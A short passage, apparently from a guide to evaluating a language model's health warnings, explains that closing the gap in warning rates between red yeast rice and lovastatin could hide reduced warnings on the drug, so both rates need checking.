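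Twin pairs, such as red yeast rice and lovastatin, need a similar check. A correction could close the gap in warning rates by making the model warn more about red yeast rice or less about lovastatin. Warning less about lovastatin would make its answers more consistent but more dangerous, so the developer should check both rates as well as the gap.
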